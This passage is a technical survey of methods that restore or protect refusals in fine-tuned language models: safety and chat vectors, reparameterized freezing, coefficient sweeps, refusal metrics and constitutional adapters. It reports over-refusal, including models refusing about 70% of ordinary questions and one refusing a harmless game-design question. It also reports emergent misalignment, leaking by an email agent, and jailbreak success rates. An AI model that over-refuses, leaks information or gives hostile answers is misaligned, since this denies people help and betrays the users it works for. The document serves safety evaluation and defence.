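A behaviour can look spread out in one set of coordinates and compact in another. Suppose that refusals in the earlier two-weight model depend only on the first weight minus the second, which is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 in the aligned model. Freezing the first weight doesn't protect refusals, because training can still change the second. Describing the same weights by their sum and difference makes it possible to freeze only the difference. This protects refusals completely and still lets training change the sum, for example by moving the weights to (1.65, 1.95).

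Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole models. Their method, WSR-Tune, protects refusals during fine-tuning, so it prevents damage and does not repair it. It runs harmful prompts and refusals through the aligned model and collects the inputs H of each weight matrix W. It then finds the main directions U of these inputs and rewrites the matrix in the new coordinates:

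HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ, and W̃ = WU

Finally, it freezes the entries of W̃ that most affect the refusals and trains the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, four kinds of attack succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Freezing the most important 10% of the original weights lowered this rate to 34.0%, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4%. Freezing just 10% of the entries of W̃ lowered it to 14.7%.

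This is good evidence that the original coordinates are poorly suited to locating safety, but it is less clear that the new ones isolate it. For any text, the gradient for a weight matrix is large along directions where the layer's inputs are large. Importance would therefore probably become more concentrated for mathematics or translation too, if one chose the coordinates using those kinds of prompts. Kim and colleagues do report that their method balances safety and task performance better than methods that work on the original weights, which suggests that the frozen entries matter more for refusals than for the new task.

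### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each team compared:

| Source | Directions it studies | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Chat vector and safety training | Useful and harmful updates | No separate directions for safety |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Safe adapter minus unsafe adapter | The same difference in other fields | Almost perpendicular |
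| Mou and colleagues | LoRA safety update | Leading directions of the original weights | Almost perpendicular |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gradient from refusals | Gradient from harmful answers | Almost opposite |
| Kim and colleagues | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Original coordinates of the weights | Safety more concentrated |

Mou and colleagues found that a safety update can avoid the leading directions of the original weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that it can share its own directions with mathematics training. Both can be true of the same update. Two gradients can also point in exactly opposite directions and lie in the same subspace, because a subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative.

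*LSSF* is harder to reconcile with the rest because it describes a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. LSSF finds this subspace from a layer's activations on harmful prompts, while the main tests by Ponkshe and colleagues use weight differences, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and mathematical prompts share their leading activation directions, so LSSF's directions may be ones that the model uses for almost any prompt.

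The evidence for the LSSF claim is also indirect, because the team inferred stability and separation from the filter's good results. Calibrating LSSF on mathematics prompts would test the claim. If the filtered vector then worked equally well, the subspace would have little to do with safety in particular.

### Why adding a vector can still work

Adding a whole vector doesn't require separate directions for safety. In the earlier RESTA example, the ideal task change was (0.1, 0.3), the safety vector was (0.2, −0.2), and fine-tuning had removed 0.6 of that vector, which left an actual update of (−0.02, 0.42). Compare two ways of repairing it:

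| Repair | Resulting update |
|---|---|
| Remove everything along the safety vector's direction | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Add 0.6 of the safety vector | (0.1, 0.3) |

Addition recovers the ideal change exactly, but removal discards part of the useful change along with the damage, because both lie along the safety vector's direction. Ponkshe and colleagues describe this situation, which is a stronger objection to projection than to addition.

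Addition still needs a suitable coefficient and a vector that has roughly the same effect in each fine-tuned model. Entanglement also makes side effects likely, since a vector that overlaps with directions important for mathematics will probably change a model's mathematical performance when the coefficient is too high. RESTA's large losses on some mathematics models are consistent with this. Adding a chat vector to a base model depends even less on the geometry, because the developer wants both instruction following and refusals and has no reason to separate them.

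The most useful missing experiment for deciding whether to reuse a safety vector would repeat Arazzi and colleagues' work on aligned models, with several training runs for each task. It would show how much the ideal corrections have in common when fine-tuning has weakened existing refusals, which is the case safety vectors are meant for.

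## Choosing the strength and testing what was restored and lost

No method yet reliably predicts how much of a vector a given model needs, so the owner has to find the coefficient by testing.

### A procedure

1. Check that the models share an ancestor. They should have the same layers and widths, and the developers' documentation should name the same base model. For a chat vector, also add it to its own base with a coefficient of 1. The result should match the aligned model apart from rounding, so a larger difference points to a mistake in the code or files.
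2. Test the original aligned model and the model that needs the vector, to establish how much safety there is to restore.
3. Split the test prompts into a validation set and a final set. Leave out any prompt that helped to build the vector.
4. Try a range of coefficients, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and then smaller steps where the results change quickly.
5. Plot refusals of harmful prompts against the task score, with one point per coefficient, and note how many harmless prompts each version refuses.
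6. Set limits for safety and over-refusal, then choose the coefficient with the best task score within those limits, using only the validation set.
7. Run the final set once, on the chosen model.

The second step can show that a repair is pointless. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) left Mistral 7B out of their experiments in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* because even the original model refused only 16% to 18% of harmful prompts.

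The separate final set matters because the best of several results is partly luck. Suppose nine coefficients all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and the owner tests each on 200 prompts. Each measured rate then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If the nine results vary independently, the lowest will be about 2.7% on average, so the owner will underestimate that coefficient's unsafe rate by nearly half.

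The range of strengths in step 4 depends on the vector. A strength of 1 is a natural upper limit for a chat vector applied to its own base model, but a safety vector has no such reference point. RESTA's usual strength of 0.5 was too weak for models fine-tuned on harmful data, while a full-strength vector ruined one medical model.

### What sweeps of the chat vector show

The best coefficient depends heavily on what one measures. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, took 18 open-weight models and added each one's chat vector to its own base in steps of one eighth, a technique known as partial adaptation. They scored the results on 21 standard language tasks, such as classification and extracting answers from a text, with a few worked examples in each prompt. They also measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to open-ended questions over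 those of GPT-4. The last column shows how this win rate changed, in points, when they replaced the full instruct model with the best mixture for the standard tasks:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best coefficient | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
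| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |

In all 18 models, a coefficient below 1 gave the best score on the standard tasks, and in 17 of them the mixture beat both the base and the instruct model. These tasks need short, exact answers, and instruction training tends to make models give wordy ones. For open-ended questions, a coefficient of 1 was usually best or close to it.

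Large models offered a better compromise between win rate and performance on the standard tasks. With a coefficient of 0.625, Llama 3 70B kept at least 99% of its win rate and improved on the standard tasks by 4.9% in relative terms. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the same benchmark on which they report results, so the gains are probably slightly too high. They tested only English and did not test safety.

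The instruct version of Mixtral 8x22B has special tokens that the base model lacks, so in their mixture İrsoy and colleagues kept the weights for those tokens at full strength and scaled everything else.

### Calibration and toxicity

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, ran a similar sweep to see whether a weaker chat vector makes models less overconfident. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To measure the error, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

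calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Alignment made this error much larger in every model. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. The aligned model was right 40% of the time, so its average confidence must have been about 93%.

The table shows part of the sweep for Gemma 3 12B. Higher ToxiGen scores indicate a safer model. At strengths up to 1, the mixtures follow an arc between the two models, but straight-line mixtures gave nearly the same results.

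| Coefficient | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | Following instructions (IFEval) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 58.1% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2% |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| 1.2 | 36.7% | 0.57 | 71.4% | – |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 0.61 | 58.8% | – |
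| 2 | 11.6% | 0.67 | 10.4% | – |

The best coefficient depends on the measure. Knowledge peaks near the middle of the range, instruction following is best with almost the whole vector, and the ToxiGen score collapses when the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.9. All of these measures get worse when the coefficient exceeds 1.

In Hu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 7B, the base model scored 60.3% on ToxiGen and the aligned model 82.8%, but every mixture scored slightly below the base, between 57.8% and 59.3%. These results don't support their argument that any mixture must be at least as safe as the base model, which is already public.

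### A worked decision

Suppose a company uses Gemma 3 12B to answer factual questions and wants more realistic confidence estimates. It will accept a loss of up to two points on IFEval and five on ToxiGen.

Judged only by MMLU-Pro, calibration error and IFEval, a coefficient of 0.9 looks like the best choice. MMLU-Pro rises by 1.6 points, and the calibration error falls from 0.53 to 0.43. IFEval drops by 0.9 points, or five of its 541 prompts.

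A coefficient of 0.9 fails on ToxiGen, where the score drops by 28.2 points, from 86.4% to 58.2%. Alignment had raised the score by 43.2 points over the base model, so removing a tenth of the vector removed about 65% of the gain. In this sweep, only a coefficient of 1 meets the company's limits. The company could next try 0.95 and 0.98, since the sweep has no points between 0.9 and 1, where the score changes most.

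ToxiGen also may not measure what the company cares about. The base and every mixture up to 0.5 score 43.2% or 43.3%, as would be expected if the model were labelling sentences as hateful or not and gave them all the same label. In that case, the drop at 0.9 would reflect a lost ability to classify hateful text and might have little to do with refusals. Hu and colleagues did not test refusals, over-refusal or jailbreaks, so the company should run those tests before accepting any coefficient below 1.

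If the company needs only better calibration, it can use temperature scaling without changing the weights. This method divides the model's scores for possible answers by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the answers, so a model that always picks the top-scoring token gives the same answers and refusals as before. Hu and colleagues point out that temperature scaling can't improve accuracy and needs labelled examples for each task.

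### Separate coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness

A chat vector has one coefficient for everything that alignment taught. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, built two vectors so that each could have its own. They started from a model with basic instruction training and a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful and the more harmless of two answers. For each quality, they trained one copy to prefer the better answer and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer the worse one. Subtracting the second copy from the first gives the vector, and the final model is

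new weights = starting weights + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

Raising either coefficient between −1 and 1 smoothly raised the matching score. The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, so adding more of the harmlessness vector also moves the weights somewhat in the direction of the helpfulness vector.

Liang and colleagues varied the two coefficients together on validation data and found the best results near 1. The lower values in the partial adaptation study are consistent with this because the vectors have different lengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes from the two harmlessness runs have a cosine of −0.68. If they are equally long, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either, since √(2 + 2 × 0.68) ≈ 1.8. A coefficient is meaningful only for a particular vector, so an owner can't copy one from a paper that built its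 vector differently.

The type of preference training made a large difference to over-refusal. The team compared DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, with PPO, which trains a model to earn a high score from a separate reward model. Preference models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4o estimated how far each answer to 817 ordinary factual questions was a refusal:

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of ordinary questions |
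|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 1.39 | 3.59 | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PPO | 1.89 | 5.48 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 1.34 | 2.47 | 26.3% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 0.32 | 3.11 | 82.5% |

In both Llama models, the PPO vectors scored highest on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the resulting models refused about 70% of ordinary questions. Choosing a vector by those two scores alone would therefore produce an assistant of little use.

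Even the DPO vectors can make a model refuse too readily. In one example, a user asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a shop, and the model with both vectors replies that nobody can design a game involving cruelty. Liang and colleagues did not use a dedicated set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so the rate of such refusals is unknown.

PPO vectors also varied much more between training runs than DPO vectors did. In the same model, PPO vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.99 for DPO vectors, so a coefficient tuned for one PPO vector may be wrong for another.

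### How measurements mislead

Searching for refusal phrases, as in the Safe LoRA tests, can misclassify responses in both directions. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that an unusual refusal, or meaningless output such as a row of symbols, counts as a successful attack because it contains none of the listed phrases. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that an otherwise helpful answer can count as a refusal because it contains a standard disclaimer.

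Searching for harmful words is no more reliable. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful data sharply reduced refusals, but a keyword-based harm score did not consistently rise, and it fell for some models.

Using a language model as the judge helps only if it judges accurately. The abliteration study compared several judges with human labels. The best, ChatGPT-5, had an agreement score of about 0.98, while phrase matching reached 0.75. Several smaller models did worse, and one correlated negatively with the human labels. The hardest cases were answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

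Refusal rates and safety rates also measure different things. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts with both a refusal detector and Llama Guard 3. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses, and in 92% of those cases the detector found no refusal but Llama Guard 3 classified the response as safe. Subtracting the unsafe rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the refusal rate. Lee and colleagues also counted a refusal only if the text was coherent, which they checked using its perplexity under the original model.

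Running a judge on harmless prompts can expose its mistakes. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect successful attacks reported them on 61% to 70% of harmless prompts, where no attack was possible. On harmful prompts, it counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The paper's refusal judge mistakenly counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated the prompt.

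Harmless prompts are also the only way to tell a careful model from one that refuses everything. A simple combined measure, Youden's J, is

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of 0. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, found that the model with the highest refusal rate, Kimi K2.6, had a J near 0. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. This average ranks models in the same order as J, but it gives a model that refuses everything 0.5, which makes that model look better than it should.

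*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that a model with a perfect safety score can still fail to answer most harmless prompts. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 512 safety examples that contained only a statement of refusal, answered none of AdvBench's harmful prompts but only 32% of XSTest's harmless ones. Another version, trained on examples that contained only the reasons for refusing, answered 2% of the harmful prompts and 75% of the harmless ones. If every other response was a refusal, J is 0.32 for the first version and 0.73 for the second, so the second is a much better model despite its slightly worse safety score.

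### The minimum set of tests

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Refusals that the vector did not restore |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | Over-refusal |
| Jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns | Refusals that work only against plain requests |
| The downstream task | Loss of what fine-tuning taught |
| General ability, including instructions and code | Damage outside the task |
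| Language of the answers | Answers or refusals that users can't read |

The size of each test also matters. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers of about 3%.

Over-refusal is the test most often left out. It is missing from the papers that introduced the chat vector, MergeAlign, RESTA, Safe LoRA, LSSF, EnchTable and SafeMERGE, but the Safety Arithmetic paper includes it. The SafeMERGE paper also omits jailbreak tests, and the three studies that moved the Llama 3 vector to Llama 3.1 include no safety tests. Huang and colleagues did check which language the answers were in.

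### Whether restored refusals mean restored alignment

A model can refuse harmful requests and still behave badly when nobody asks it to. One cause is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied what merging does to this behaviour. They used LoRA adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice and merged them with other adapters:

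merged adapter = (1 − m) × misaligned adapter + m × partner

The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. When two misaligned adapters are merged, 100% is the average of their original rates, weighted by their shares in the merge.

| Model | Partner | m = 0.1 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.4 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Another misaligned adapter | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
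| Qwen2.5 14B | Harmless adapter | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Another misaligned adapter | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless adapter | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Merging with a harmless adapter removed the broad misalignment, but the narrow harm was harder to remove. In the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, 10% of the broad misalignment remained at m = 0.4, compared with 37% of the bad behaviour on medical questions. Across four adapters and seven values of m, significantly more of the narrow behaviour than of the broad misalignment remained in 22 of 28 cases, and significantly less in none. A merged model can therefore pass a test with general questions and still give dangerous advice in the field it was trained on.

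The same pattern appeared when Zhou and Rodolà scaled down a misaligned adapter on its own. Scaling it down is equivalent to averaging the fine-tuned model with the model it came from, so the warning applies directly to averaging as a repair. It may not apply to RESTA, which doesn't shrink the fine-tuning update. In either case, the owner's tests should include harmful prompts from the model's own field, as the SafeTune team's did for its credit-risk assistant.

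Merging can also remove the narrow harm. One strongly aligned partner, at its natural size, removed both kinds of misalignment at m = 0.1. Zhou and Rodolà tested only adapters, and their figures depend on an AI judge, though it agreed reasonably well with a second judge and a human.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested more directly whether a portable weight difference can improve conduct as well as refusals. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and conversations in which an AI behaves according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and a similar number based on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. They trained one small LoRA adapter on each collection and subtracted:

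constitutional adapter = constitution adapter − careful-work adapter

The subtraction is meant to remove effects of the writing style and format. Lowet and Kurzeja trained both adapters on a base model, then added the difference to its aligned version, without using any harmful requests or jailbreaks.

They compared the result with steering the model's activations towards refusal. The table shows approximate results for Qwen3.5 4B, calculated from the changes they report and averaged over three training runs for the adapter:

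| Test | Original | Refusal steering | Constitutional adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, four fixed jailbreaks | 35% | 11% | 4% |
| Attack success, Crescendo (several turns) | 99% | 91% | 75% |
| Attack success, ActorAttack (several turns) | 95% | 88% | 59% |
| Misconduct in simulated conversations (1 to 10) | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Leaks embarrassing information as an email agent | 39% | 8% | 3% |
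| Refuses harmless prompts (XSTest) | 5% | 15% | 24% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 46% | 44% | 25% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 78% | 77% | 64% |

The adapter defended better against jailbreaks than refusal steering did, although most attacks spread over several turns still succeeded. Both methods reduced misconduct by the same average amount, but steering harmed programming performance much less. Making a model more likely to refuse can evidently improve some of its other behaviour too. Neither method much reduced unfaithful reasoning, in which the model's stated reasons don't match its actual ones. That score started at 7.8 and stayed above 7 with both.

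The leaking test shows why safety and ability should be tested together. The test counts a leak only if the model calls a software function to carry it out. Lowet and Kurzeja also tried a form of steering trained only on the careful-work documents. It cut leaking by about 24 points despite having no ethical content, but it also cut the function-calling score by 33 points, so the model may have leaked less only because it became worse at using its tools. This doesn't seem to explain the constitutional adapter's result, because the careful-work LoRA adapter lowered the function-calling score by about 10 points without reducing leaking.

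Lowet and Kurzeja tried strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and found a smooth trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts. But the trade-off differed between training runs. At a strength of 1, the increase in XSTest refusals ranged from 7 to 35 points across the three runs, so each new adapter needs its own sweep of strengths.

Lowet and Kurzeja test more of the minimum set than most, but they don't check the language of the answers. They trained their adapter on examples of principled behaviour rather than on refusals, so their results don't show whether a chat vector or RESTA's safety vector would reduce misconduct.
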